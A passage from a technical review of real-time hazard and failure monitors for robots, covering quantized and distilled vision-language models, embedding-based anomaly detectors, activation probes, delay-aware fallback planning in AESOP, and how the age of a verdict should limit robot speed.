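| Shorter prompt with NF4 (Runwal and colleagues) | 0.80 → 0.85 s | Recall 47.0% → 5.7% |

*LocalNav* measured success at finding objects over 3,000 simulated searches, so chance alone can shift its success rates by about a percentage point. Rewarding the model for short answers worked better than training it to imitate them, because it was also rewarded for progress in the search and could learn which parts of its reasoning it needed. The 4-bit version wrote longer answers, 203 tokens instead of 165, which offset part of its gain in speed.

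Shortening answers reduces delay only up to a point. *LocalNav*'s prompts averaged about 2,750 tokens, and the AGX Orin took 2.2 seconds to process one before generating any output. Even a one-word answer would take at least that long, so further reductions have to come from the input.

Discarding image tokens is risky for a monitor because the software must pick out what is important before the model has judged the scene. In the navigation study by Wang and colleagues, the software kept patches that resembled the encoder's summary of the whole image and differed from patches already chosen. A small diver-down flag could score poorly on resemblance to that summary. With 90% of the tokens removed, the simulated robot passed through its goal area more often than before, but it also failed to stop there more often. Three other methods did worse, with success rates of 28 to 41%.

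Lowering the resolution carries a similar risk because it removes fine detail from the whole image. In Pohland and colleagues' object-mapping test, halving the image width and height lost 15% of the objects.

Runwal and colleagues' shorter prompt saved no time and made the model miss nearly every damaged road. With an even shorter prompt, the software couldn't interpret any of the answers because they lacked the expected format. On a robot, this would also leave the hazard undetected, even though the failure is in formatting rather than vision.

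### Tests for a compressed monitor

A compressed monitor needs its own safety test, on the robot's computer and with the exact prompt, number of images and answer limit that it will use in operation. Kadvani and colleagues found that published speed and accuracy figures for quantized models rarely come from the same version of a model, so a designer can't combine them from different sources. The test should include the following checks:

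- **Compare it with the 16-bit original on the same scenes.** Report recall and the false positive rate for both, and list the hazards that only the original caught. Accuracy should not decide the result.
- **Use enough hazards.** Kadvani and colleagues give the standard error of a measured rate *p* over *n* cases as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a recall of 90%, that is 3.7 points with 66 hazards and 2 points with 225. Overlapping clips of one event count as less than separate hazards.
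- **Set the alarm threshold again.** Adjust it on separate data until both versions have the same false positive rate, then compare recall. This shows whether the compressed model has lost the ability to recognise hazards or has only become more reluctant to report them.
- **Count unusable answers.** Record "Unknown", cut-off and unreadable answers separately, and treat them in the test as the robot would treat them in operation.
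- **Include poor images.** Blur, darkness and small or distant hazards can reveal losses that clear pictures hide.
- **Check what the software actually quantized.** In early runs, Xu, Jin and colleagues' software skipped the activations in one part of OpenVLA-OFT, which made the model look far more robust than it was.

If recall falls, an easy first repair is to restore the output layers or the image encoder to higher precision. The designer then has to repeat the whole test, because Xu, Jin and colleagues found that quantizing two groups of layers together could make a policy fail even when quantizing either group alone did almost no harm.

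## Can a smaller specialist do the monitor's job?

A quantized monitor is still a general model with billions of parameters, but a designer can also give part of its job to a smaller, more specialised model. Some specialists are very fast. One detects unfamiliar scenes about 19 times a second on an AGX Orin, and another checks a policy's progress in a fraction of a millisecond. But an unfamiliar scene may be harmless, and a robot may do something dangerous while making normal progress on its task. Small VLMs can learn to recognise dangerous events directly, although the evidence so far covers only the kinds of event in their training data.

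### Training a small model on a large model's answers

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of one task. In distillation, a larger model (the teacher) generates the answers in those examples. The smaller model (the student) receives the same images and prompts, and training adjusts its weights until it assigns a high probability to each token the teacher generated.

*LocalNav* needed little data to train its student model, Qwen3.5-4B, a VLM with 4 billion parameters. Three frontier models served as teachers. They searched simulated homes for objects, and the developers kept only the answers from successful searches, about 500 per teacher. Each example contained an image, a list of the rooms and objects found so far, and the teacher's reasoning and choice of action. The developers left the student's image encoder unchanged and trained only a small set of added weights.

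| Teacher | Teacher's success | Student's success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.0% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.6% | 30.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.7% | 35.2% |

The best student was trained on Claude's answers, although another teacher did better at the task itself. Claude's answers averaged 606 tokens, while the visible parts of Gemini's and GPT's averaged 206 and 286, so Claude may have given the student more reasoning to learn from. The student also learned to write long answers, and it took about 29 seconds per query on an AGX Orin. Further training that rewarded short answers cut this to about 11 seconds, close to the average for Gemini through its API, and 4-bit weights cut it to about 7.

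The method would suit a monitor because it requires only the teacher's written answers, not access to its weights. Selecting the good answers would be harder, because a simulator can check whether a robot has found a sofa, but a person may have to label each scene as dangerous or harmless before a designer can discard the teacher's mistakes. The student was also tested on the same task it had practised, only in different homes, so its results don't show how well a distilled monitor would recognise a hazard unlike any in its training examples.

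### Teaching a model to recognise collisions

Bhat, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested small monitors more directly in *VLM-AutoDrive*. They fine-tuned two VLMs to classify short dashcam clips as normal driving, a near-collision or a collision. The models were Cosmos-Reason1-7B, which Runwal and colleagues used as a driving monitor, and NVILA-8B, a general video model.

The team cut about 10,000 recordings into 53,000 clips of 4 to 6 seconds. People had labelled the events, and larger models wrote much of the remaining training text. Gemini described the clips, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote questions and answers about them, and a DeepSeek model wrote reasoning that led to a label. The team discarded any reasoning that ended in the wrong label.

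The test used 66 clips of each type. The counts below follow from the published recall and accuracy figures.

| Model | Collisions recognised | Near-collisions recognised | Normal clips recognised | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason1, original | 0 | 5 | 65 | 35.4% |
| Cosmos-Reason1, fine-tuned | 36 | 55 | 62 | 77.3% |
| NVILA, original | 0 | 33 | 44 | 38.9% |
| NVILA, fine-tuned | 46 | 61 | 64 | 86.4% |

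A monitor doesn't have to tell a collision from a near-collision as long as it raises an alarm for both. By that measure, the fine-tuned Cosmos-Reason1 caught about 85% of the 132 events and raised false alarms on 6% of the normal clips. NVILA caught about 96%, with false alarms on 3%. Before fine-tuning, Cosmos-Reason1 caught only about 8%. In Runwal and colleagues' test, however, the original model raised alarms in 47% of harmless scenes. The two tests used different prompts and clips, so how readily a model raises an alarm before fine-tuning seems to depend heavily on such details.

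The proportions of the training data also mattered. When Bhat and colleagues trained the model on the natural mix, in which only about 1,000 of the 53,000 clips showed collisions, it correctly identified no collisions. They had to repeat the collision clips many times in the training data. Other hazards would need similar treatment, and for many of them nobody has 1,000 recordings.

These models would not yet work as monitors, because the clips show events that have already happened. Recognising a past collision is useful to an insurer or someone searching old recordings, but it is too late to prevent it. The models also need many images to be accurate. Accuracy was 40.9% with one image per second, 65.7% with 15 and 76.3% with 30. At the highest rate, the model reads 180 images per clip, compared with five in Runwal and colleagues' video test. Fine-tuning leaves the time per token unchanged,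 but the extra images would make each verdict much slower.

Answer length is less of a problem for the fine-tuned Cosmos-Reason1, which was right 77.3% of the time when it answered directly and 63.1% when it reasoned first. Sinha and colleagues generally found that reasoning first improved accuracy in models with no special training. Bhat and colleagues suspect that it lowered accuracy in their model because their reasoning examples were too few and too similar. Answering directly is also faster, which suits a monitor.

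Specialisation can also weaken a model's other abilities. A version trained without reasoning examples could no longer write out its reasoning when asked, and training on multiple-choice questions alone made the model worse at following other instructions. A designer who chose a VLM for its broad knowledge therefore has to test whether the fine-tuned version still recognises hazards outside its speciality.

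### Comparing each scene with normal ones

A smaller type of detector uses an embedding model, which turns a text or image into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. This list is called an embedding, and similar inputs get similar embeddings. The model reads its input once and, because it writes no text, needs no decode stage. In their AESOP system, Sinha and colleagues use an embedding model as the fast detector that decides when to call their large model.

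Before deployment, the robot records normal operation. For each recorded image, an object detector called OWL-ViT lists what is in view and where it is. A template combines this list with a description of the robot's task, and the embedding model converts the text into a vector *e*ᵢ. The stored vectors form a cache of normal scenes. During operation, the software converts the current image into a vector *e* in the same way and calculates

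score = −max over *i* of (*e*ᵢ · *e*) / (|*e*ᵢ| |*e*|)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A score near −1 means the cache contains a close match, and a higher score means the scene is less familiar.

The software sets the alarm threshold by scoring each stored scene against all the others and taking a quantile of those scores, such as the value that 95% of them do not exceed.

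Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the cache holds scenes A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The similarity is 0.80 between A and B, 0.60 between A and C, and 0.96 between B and C. A scores −0.80 against the other scenes, while B and C each score −0.96. With only three scenes, the 95% threshold is the highest score, −0.80.

- **A familiar scene**, (0.96, 0.28), is closest to A, with a similarity of 0.96. Its score of −0.96 is below the threshold, so the robot carries on.
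- **An unfamiliar scene**, (−0.6, 0.8), is closest to C, with a similarity of only 0.28. Its score of −0.28 is above the threshold, so the detector raises an alarm.

A 95% threshold is set to flag about 5% of normal scenes. At ten checks a second, that means one false alarm every two seconds on average, each triggering a call to the large model. The false alarms would probably come in bursts, because consecutive images look alike. For their real drone, Sinha and colleagues instead recorded some scenes with unfamiliar objects and chose a threshold that flagged at least 90% of them.

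The parts of the system were timed from an AGX Orin. The GPT models ran in the cloud and generated written reasoning before their answers.

| Part | Average time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| OWL-ViT object detector | 25 ms | 2 ms |
| MPNet embedding model, 110 million parameters | 28 ms | 5 ms |
| Mistral embedding model, 7 billion parameters | 320 ms | 80 ms |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.1 s | 0.85 s |
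| GPT-4 | 18.9 s | 3.9 s |

OWL-ViT and MPNet together take 53 ms, which allows about 19 checks a second. With Mistral, the total is 345 ms, or about three checks a second. If the detector checks one image after another, the indoor robot from the earlier sections could stop within 0.7 m with MPNet and 1.6 m with Mistral.

### How accurate is the fast detector?

The larger embedding model was much better at recognising unusual driving scenes. Sinha and colleagues tested the detectors on simulated drives past a stop sign printed on a billboard and a truck carrying traffic lights. They also tried CLIP, which embeds the image directly and needs no list of objects. Balanced accuracy averages the share of unusual scenes flagged and the share of normal scenes left unflagged, so guessing scores 0.50.

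| Detector | Unusual scenes caught | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 69% | 5% | 0.82 |
| Mistral | 95% | 5% | 0.95 |
| CLIP | 86% | 5% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4V, with written reasoning | 89% | 10% | 0.90 |

The detector that ran 19 checks a second missed almost a third of the unusual scenes. MPNet's accuracy fell as the number of objects in view increased, while Mistral's stayed steady.

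Both text-based detectors also worked from corrected object lists, which a robot would not have. OWL-ViT often misread the simulated images, so the researchers deleted its false detections and added the objects it had missed. With the uncorrected lists, Mistral's accuracy was at most 0.70. The researchers argue that object detection would be more reliable on real images, but these driving tests can't confirm that.

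CLIP avoids this problem but reacts to harmless changes in appearance. In the main test, its cache included normal images from the routes where the unusual objects later appeared. When the researchers removed those images, CLIP's false positive rate rose from 5% to 57%. Mistral's rose only to 19%, because a list of objects leaves out how a street looks. A delivery robot with a CLIP detector might therefore raise frequent false alarms in a new neighbourhood until someone recorded normal images there.

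The recordings should be varied as well as numerous. In a test that used text descriptions of an air taxi's surroundings, accuracy depended strongly on how many of the normal objects and situations the cache covered. With too few examples, a detector could confuse a single bird, which was normal, with an abnormal swarming flock. With nearly complete coverage, MPNet reached 93% accuracy and Mistral 94%, compared with 86% for GPT-4 with written reasoning. GPT-4 had no record of what was normal for this aircraft, so much of the small models' advantage probably came from the cache.

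### Reading the policy's own activations

If a neural network controls the robot, an even smaller monitor can reuse the activations that the policy has already computed. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, estimate from them how much of a task remains:

estimated share remaining = *w* · *z* + *b*

Here *z* contains the activations of one layer, averaged over its tokens, and *w* and *b* together contain about 2,000 learned numbers. This formula is called a linear probe. It is trained only on successful demonstrations. In a demonstration of length *T*, the correct value at time *t* is 1 − *t*/*T*, which falls steadily from 1 to 0, so nobody has to label the data by hand.

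During operation, the monitor compares the estimate with the share of the task that should remain if the robot were on schedule. Suppose successful runs last 20 seconds on average, so half the task should remain after 10 seconds. If the probe estimates that 0.8 remains, the robot is behind by 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm if that gap exceeds its threshold. It ignores robots that are ahead of schedule.

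The probe takes 0.026 ms on an RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card. Robometer, a 4-billion-parameter VLM that estimates progress from video, takes 550 ms on the same card, about 21,000 times as long. The probe's time excludes computing the activations, which the policy has already done. The monitor gets a new reading only when the policy runs again. One run of π0.5, the policy in this study, took 44 to 318 ms on a Jetson Thor in Xu and colleagues' tests, depending on the software and weight precision. Each policy needs its own probe, and the operator must have access to the policy's activations.

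Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the probe with several other detectors. SAFE is a small classifier that also reads the policy's activations, but it is trained on failed episodes as well as successful ones. FIPER checks for unfamiliar observations and for uncertainty in the policy's planned actions, and the researchers tested these two parts separately.

The scores are AUROC values, where AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen failure a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In 600 simulated episodes, half of them failures, the probe scored 0.91 on whole episodes and 0.79 on single moments. The next table shows the results for simulated tasks that were not in the detectors' training data.

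| Detector | Needs failed episodes for training | Whole episodes | Single moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | No | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| SAFE, judging each moment separately | Yes | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| SAFE, with memory of earlier moments | Yes | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| FIPER, action uncertainty | No | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The probe's main advantage here is that it can be trained without examples of failure. Causing hundreds of failures on a real robot can be expensive, and some would damage the robot.

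On a real robot arm, performance varied much more between tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues recorded 20 attempts at each of six tasks, half of them failures. The table gives the scores for single moments. It includes FAIL-Detect, which learns what normal activations look like and flags departures from them. It also includes a fine-tuned version of Robometer that, like SAFE, learned from both failed and successful episodes.

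| Task | Progress probe | SAFE, each moment separately | FIPER, unfamiliar observations | FAIL-Detect | Robometer, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Put a knife in a bowl | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Pick up one of two stacked spoons | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Move an open bag of candy | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
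| Move an open bag of coffee | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Pour coffee beans | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Plain mean | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The study reports an average score of 0.78 for the probe and 0.69 for FAIL-Detect, which would make the probe the best detector. However, FAIL-Detect ranks first in a simple average of the published task scores. The study may have averaged them differently, but the ranking is uncertain either way because each task had ten failures.

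The probe did worst on pouring coffee beans into a bowl without spilling any. It scored 0.26, which means it usually rated the failed moments as less suspicious than the successful ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that beans can spill even when the arm moves normally, and that a few spilled beans take up little of the image. A spill also may not slow the arm down, so the task can appear to be on schedule. But when they left this task out of the training data, the probe scored 0.84. A probe should not normally do better on a task it has never seen, so neither score is reliable.

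*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve on SAFE's training method, which labels every moment of a failed episode as a failure, including the moments before anything went wrong. The paper trains its detector to score the most suspicious moment in a failed episode higher than the most suspicious moment in a successful one. It also trains the detector to keep scores in a failed episode low before their sharpest rise and high after it.

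On a real arm, this detector reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on unfamiliar cube tasks and 0.97 on unfamiliar kitchen tasks, compared with 0.80 and 0.88 for SAFE. On unfamiliar simulated tasks with π0.5, it scored 0.71, compared with 0.64 for SAFE and 0.59 for FIPER's action score. The thresholds in these tests allowed false alarms in up to 15 to 25% of successful episodes, so a robot could interrupt as many as one in four tasks it would have completed.

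Park and colleagues also compared their detector with an 8-billion-parameter VLM that watched the video. The detector took 1 ms per step and had a balanced accuracy of 0.84, while the VLM took 2.3 seconds and scored 0.71. However, the VLM had no training on these tasks, and an episode counted as a failure if the VLM judged even one frame to be a failure, so a long successful episode gave it many chances to raise a false alarm. Requiring two or three such frames might have improved its score, but with a longer delay.

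### A fast detector can still raise the alarm late

A detector's computing time is how long it needs to process an input, and its detection time is how long it takes to raise an alarm. The two can differ by many seconds because the early signs of a failure may be too weak to cross the threshold.

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured both in simulation. The table shows how many failures each detector had caught by each of three points in the episode, with its threshold set to allow 5% false alarms. The last column gives the average time of the first alarm in failed episodes, using a separately calibrated threshold.

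| Detector | Caught by 50% of the episode | Caught by 75% | Caught by the end | Average first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 19% | 54% | 64% | 60% |
| SAFE, each moment separately | 8% | 41% | 77% | 75% |
| SAFE, with memory | 37% | 59% | 72% | 53% |
| Robometer, original | 8% | 21% | 33% | 67% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 34% | 62% | 72% | 56% |

In a failed episode of 30 seconds, the progress probe would raise its first alarm after 18 seconds on average, and the fine-tuned Robometer after 16.8. Robometer takes much longer to compute, but adding another 0.55 seconds for computation would barely delay its alarm, which would still come slightly before the probe's.

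Some of this delay is unavoidable, because the percentages are measured from the start of the episode and a robot that drops a cup halfway through has not failed before then. Park and colleagues used a language model to mark when each failure began in their simulated videos, and their detector raised alarms close to those times.

The progress probe, however, has a built-in delay that a faster processor can't shorten. If a robot gets stuck at the start of a task that normally takes 20 seconds, the estimated share of the task remaining stays at 1 while the expected share falls by 0.05 every second. With a threshold of 0.25 for the gap between them, the alarm comes after 5 seconds. Lowering the threshold would shorten the delay but raise more false alarms when a robot is only slightly slow.

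The reaction-delay formula in the first section assumes that the monitor recognises a hazard in the first image that shows it. If a detector has to collect evidence over time, the designer must add that time to the delay. A stopping distance based on 0.026 ms alone would be far too short.

Agia uses different detectors for urgent and less urgent failures. His system, Sentinel, has a fast check for erratic movement, which could knock things over or cause a collision. The policy plans several movements ahead, so each new plan overlaps the previous one. At every step, Sentinel samples a batch of possible plans, measures how much the overlapping parts have changed, and adds that to a running total. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds the range seen in successful runs. Meanwhile, a VLM checks the video for stalled progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which Agia considers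 acceptable because a stuck robot rarely needs immediate intervention.

Together, the two detectors caught over 97% of failures in Agia's tests with simulated and real robots. But when Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the fast check with a different policy, π0.5, on a real arm, its average AUROC was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. A detector built around one policy's behaviour may therefore not suit another.

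### Unusual or stalled does not mean dangerous

A robot that smoothly puts a metal fork in a microwave is making normal progress, so a progress probe has no basis for an alarm, and neither does an embedding detector if the scene is familiar. A harmless keyboard, on the other hand, triggered Sinha and colleagues' detector. Since neither method measures danger, another component still has to judge whether a scene is dangerous.

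Judging whether a scene was dangerous took a much more capable model than recognising that it was unusual. In their text-based air taxi test, Sinha and colleagues gave language models only unusual scenes and asked whether the aircraft should continue or use a fallback. GPT-4 with written reasoning chose a fallback in 89% of the dangerous scenes and 10% of the harmless ones. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, chose one in 52% of the dangerous scenes and 46% of the harmless ones, which is close to guessing. MPNet, which has a sixtieth of Llama 2's parameters, had outperformed GPT-4 at recognising unusual scenes in the same setting.

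Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer small models do better. *Hazard or Anomaly?* (Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs on 610 synthetic images that were safe, unusual but harmless, dangerous but ordinary, or both unusual and dangerous. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming that each group contributed equally, as the study's sampling method implies.

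| Model | Hazards caught, instructions only | False positive rate | Hazards caught, with four examples | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 94% | 63% | 79% | 26% |
| Mistral Large | 94% | 58% | 80% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 43% | 90% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 27% | 88% | 19% |

With instructions alone, the 3-billion-parameter model caught nearly every hazard but also called most of the harmless images dangerous. Four worked examples in the prompt reduced its false alarms by more than half, but it then missed about one hazard in five. With the same kind of examples, the share of hazards caught fell far less for the larger GPT-4.1 and Gemini models.

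The models also had to label each image separately as unusual or not and as dangerous or not. With the four examples, Ministral 3B got 32% of these labels wrong, a 14-billion-parameter version 28%, Mistral Large 26% and Gemini 3 Flash 23%. Indukuri and colleagues conclude that VLMs often mistake unusual things for dangerous ones. On another set of images, for example, models mistook ketchup on a person for blood. The researchers' own labels came from a few people without safety training, who sometimes disagreed about what was unusual, so small differences between models may not mean much.

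In AESOP, the large model runs only after the fast detector raises an alarm, so it can correct false alarms but not misses. If MPNet catches 69% of dangerous scenes and the large model recognises the danger in 89% of those, the system catches 61%. With Mistral as the detector, it catches 85%. These percentages come from two different tests, so the totals are only illustrative. Agia's VLM runs alongside the fast check and doesn't wait for an alarm. A designer could do the same with a hazard monitor by sending it an image at regular intervals as well as after each alarm. This would use more computing power but could catch dangers the small detector missed.

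## How can a robot stay safe while it waits for a slow answer?

After a fast detector raises an alarm, the robot has to wait seconds for a slow model to judge the scene. If it carries on as planned, it may pass the last point at which it could have turned away. Stopping at every alarm would let harmless objects, such as a keyboard, interrupt its work, and a drone can't switch off its rotors in mid-air. In AESOP, the two-stage system of Sinha and colleagues, the robot keeps moving until the answer arrives, but only in ways that keep its fallbacks within reach.

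### Keeping the escape routes open

Engineers first define several safe regions, such as a second landing box or a holding zone. The planner divides time into short steps and looks *T* steps ahead. At every step it calculates a normal plan towards the goal and a recovery plan to each available safe region, under four conditions:

1. Every plan starts from the robot's current state, follows a mathematical model of its motion, and respects the limits on its motors and the space it may use.
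2. Each recovery plan ends in its safe region within the planning horizon *T*.
3. The normal plan and all the recovery plans have the same first command.
4. The recovery plans have the same first *K* commands, where *K* is the longest the slow model may take to answer, counted in steps.

Among the plans that meet these conditions, the planner picks the ones that allow the best progress towards the goal. The robot carries out only the first command and then plans again.

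The third condition lets the robot switch to a recovery plan after any step. The fourth matters once the detector raises an alarm. At that point the planner fixes the list of available regions, the slow model starts choosing between them, and both *K* and *T* shrink by one at each step. Every command the robot executes while it waits is part of all the recovery plans. When the answer arrives, the robot follows the plan to the chosen region, or returns to its task if the model classifies the scene as harmless.

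The robot usually has to slow down while it waits, although this isn't one of the stated conditions. Suppose the indoor robot from the earlier sections is moving at 1.5 m/s along a corridor, with a side bay 4 m ahead and a loading area beyond it. It can't reverse, and the answer may take 4.3 seconds. At full speed, it would travel 6.5 m in that time and pass the bay. To keep both the bay and the loading area as options, it has to slow to about 0.86 m/s as soon as the alarm comes.

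### What the planner guarantees

Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot always respects its limits and can always reach at least one safe region. If the slow model chooses a region, the robot is inside it at most *T* + 1 steps after the alarm and stays there. The proof needs four assumptions:

- The planner can find a valid set of plans at the start.
- The robot can remain in each safe region indefinitely. A landed drone meets this condition, and a hovering one meets it until its battery runs low.
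- The motion model predicts exactly where each command takes the robot.
- The slow model answers within *K* steps.

The proof shows that if valid plans exist at one step, they also exist at the next, and therefore at every later step. The robot carries out the first command, which all the plans share, and arrives exactly where predicted. The rest of each recovery plan is still valid but one step too short. Since the robot can remain in the safe region, adding one more step of staying there completes the plan.

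After an alarm, the planning horizon also shrinks, so the rest of each plan is long enough to cover it. All the listed regions stay reachable until the robot has used up the shared commands. If the answer has arrived by then, the robot follows the chosen plan to its end.

Before an alarm, the theorem guarantees only one reachable region. After each step, the remaining plans share *K* − 1 commands, and the planner may be unable to add another shared command that works for several regions. This problem doesn't arise with a single region, because its plan doesn't have to share commands with a plan for another region. If only one region is reachable, the slow model can only choose between sending the robot there and letting it carry on.

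The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the model chooses well, and it can't help if the fast detector misses the hazard. It covers only obstacles that the planner knows about, so it doesn't cover a person who walks into the drone's path.

### Tests in simulation and on a drone

Sinha and colleagues compared three planners in 500 simulated drone flights. A hazard appeared at a random moment between 1 and 4 seconds into each flight, and the slow model took up to 1.5 seconds to choose a landing region.

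| Planner | Keeps recovery plans ready | Allows for the delay | Reached the chosen region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | No | No | 15% |
| Fallback-safe | Yes | No | 23% |
| AESOP | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Recovery plans alone helped little because the drone kept flying towards its goal while the model was working. In one flight, the drone could reach two grassy fields when the alarm came. By the time the model chose a field, the drone's recovery plans led to a roof and a car park instead. It could no longer reach the grass and crash-landed.

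The 100% is expected, because the simulation met the theorem's assumptions. The other two planners' low scores are more informative, because they show how much a delay of only 1.5 seconds matters. The 1.5-second figure came from another group's measurements of GPT-4, and GPT-4 took far longer when Sinha and colleagues timed it themselves.

The real drone used the faster GPT-3.5 Turbo, a planning horizon of 10 seconds and a speed limit of 1 m/s. When another drone occupied the landing box, it pulled back and waited for the model's answer. Its initial movement was the same whether the second box was free or occupied, because the recovery plans were still identical at that point. In the test with a keyboard, the drone slowed down, then sped up again once the model had judged the keyboard harmless.

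The trials also showed a flaw in the motion model, which left out ground effect, the extra lift that rotors produce close to a surface. Ground effect pushed the drone upwards as it came down on the second box, where the motion-tracking system also had a blind spot, and the drone made a small jump before it landed. The jump was harmless over a box in a laboratory, but it shows that the third assumption holds only approximately on real hardware.

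### Choosing how long to wait

To set *K*, Sinha and colleagues sent 500 test queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo using the drone's own prompt. The answers took 3.1 seconds on average, but a few took much longer. They chose 4.3 seconds, within which 95% of the answers arrived.

About one call in twenty may therefore take longer than the proof allows. No answer was late in the trials, but that is weak evidence, because even if each call has a 5% chance of being late, there is a 77% chance that five calls in a row will all be on time. After 14 alarms, at least one late answer is more likely than not. Late answers probably come in clusters, because a congested network slows many calls at once.

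A larger *K* makes late answers rarer but slows the robot more after every alarm, including false ones. In the corridor example, raising *K* from 4.3 to 8 seconds would lower the speed during the wait from 0.86 to 0.46 m/s. *K* must also be shorter than the planning horizon, so GPT-4, which took an average of 18.9 seconds to answer, would not have worked with the drone's settings.

If the answer is late, the recovery plans diverge and the robot has to follow one without knowing which is right. Its choice may put the regions the other plans lead to out of reach. Sinha and colleagues leave how the robot should respond to a timeout for future work.

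### Verdicts go out of date

An answer that arrives on time can still be out of date, because AESOP's slow model assesses the scene as it was when the alarm came. The published algorithm runs the fast detector only during normal operation, so if someone steps onto the second landing box during the wait, nothing triggers the slow model to reassess the scene.

In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) studied this problem in software systems that adjust themselves while a language model approves each change. They argue that an approval has to be correct when the model gives it and still valid when the system uses it. Each approval should therefore carry the time of the observation behind it and a rule for when it expires. Its age should be measured from that observation rather than from when the answer arrives, and the system should have a fallback ready in case the approval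 has expired. A robot can measure this age with its own clock by timestamping each image before sending it and comparing the timestamp with the current time when the verdict comes back.

How long a verdict lasts depends on the scene. Shraga and colleagues estimate it as

lifetime in steps = distance from the safety limit ÷ recent change per step

If a robot must stay 2 m from people, the nearest person is 5 m away and the gap has been shrinking by 0.5 m per step, an approval expires after six steps. In five simulated systems, between 3.4% and 24.7% of correct approvals had become wrong eight steps later. The expiry rule reduced this to between 0% and 1.8%. Performance was measured in only one system, where the rule did not reduce it but a fixed age limit reduced it noticeably. None of the systems was a robot, and the expiry estimate assumes that the near future resembles the recent past.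 A person who suddenly starts running can make an approval invalid long before it expires.

In *Slow Brain, Fast Planner*, Peng, He and colleagues (2026) tested a real delivery robot that acted on old answers. A VLM picked one of several paths that a fast planner had proposed, and its answer took 1.5 to 3 seconds over a mobile network. When the robot followed the chosen path until the next answer arrived, a person had to intervene 8.15 times per 100 m. With the planner alone, a person had to intervene 3.49 times per 100 m, so acting on old answers was worse than having no VLM.

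The best version needed 0.87 takeovers per 100 m. It calculated new paths five times a second and gave a bonus to those that resembled the VLM's choice, but the bonus faded as that choice got older. With a time constant of 4 seconds, for example, the bonus falls to 61% of its original value after 2 seconds and 14% after 8. Answers sometimes arrived out of order, so the robot used the one with the newest timestamp rather than the latest arrival.

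Letting an answer's influence fade as it ages suits advice about which path to take, or an "all clear", but it is risky for a warning. A report of a fire should stand until a newer image shows that the fire is out.

*Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) shows how an expiry rule can fail. A control barrier function is a formula that limits how quickly a robot may approach an obstacle. If *h* measures the remaining safety margin, the robot may reduce it no faster than *αh*, so a smaller *α* makes the robot keep further away. In the paper's system, a VLM lowers *α* when it detects a reason for caution, such as a person. Geometry and speed set an upper limit on *α*.

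The robot discards the VLM's score after 1.8 seconds and then uses the upper limit, the boldest setting allowed. In tests, the robot left 1.55 m around a person with the VLM and 0.96 m with geometry alone, so losing the VLM could bring it closer to people. The robot counts the 1.8 seconds from when the score arrives, not from when the image was taken. This hardly matters at the average delay of 0.16 seconds, but if the delay rose to 5 seconds, the robot could act on an image that was almost 7 seconds old.

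*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) describes a filter for constant, known delays. It checks the state the robot will be in when a command takes effect, instead of its current state. The proof must assume that the robot is safe during the first delay, since no new command can act before then. A VLM's delay varies, so it is harder to handle this way.

### Matching speed to the age of the last verdict

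The stopping formula gives a maximum speed for a fixed delay, but a robot's delay changes with the network and the load on its computer. *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* therefore proposes that a vehicle check, while driving, whether the time from an obstacle's appearance to braking is within a limit that depends on the vehicle's current speed and brakes.

A robot can follow such a rule without predicting the next delay. Suppose its latest "all clear" covers the space up to a distance *L* from where it took the image, and it has travelled a distance *s* since then. It can still stop inside the cleared space if

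*v* ≤ √(2*a*(*L* − *s*))

With *L* = 3 m and braking at 2 m/s², the indoor robot can keep its speed of 1.5 m/s for 2.4 m, or 1.6 seconds. If no newer verdict has arrived by then, it must start braking, and it stops at 3 m. If the monitor judges one image after another, the robot can keep up 1.5 m/s continuously only if the latency is at most 0.8 seconds, because the image behind each verdict is two latencies old by the time the next verdict arrives.

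Using a more accurate model can therefore mean that the robot has to move more slowly. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) tested how well VLMs could identify what was safe and unsafe for a robot in 100 images. The models ran on an L40, a data-centre GPU. The last column applies the rule above to their latencies, again with 3 m of cleared space.

| Model | Safe cases correct | Unsafe cases correct | Latency | Highest steady speed |
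|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 83% | 67% | 2.2 s | 0.66 m/s |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion, no written reasoning | 61% | 77% | 2.8 s | 0.52 m/s |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 91% | 85% | 4.1 s | 0.36 m/s |
| Llava, 34 billion | 49% | 56% | 6.0 s | 0.25 m/s |

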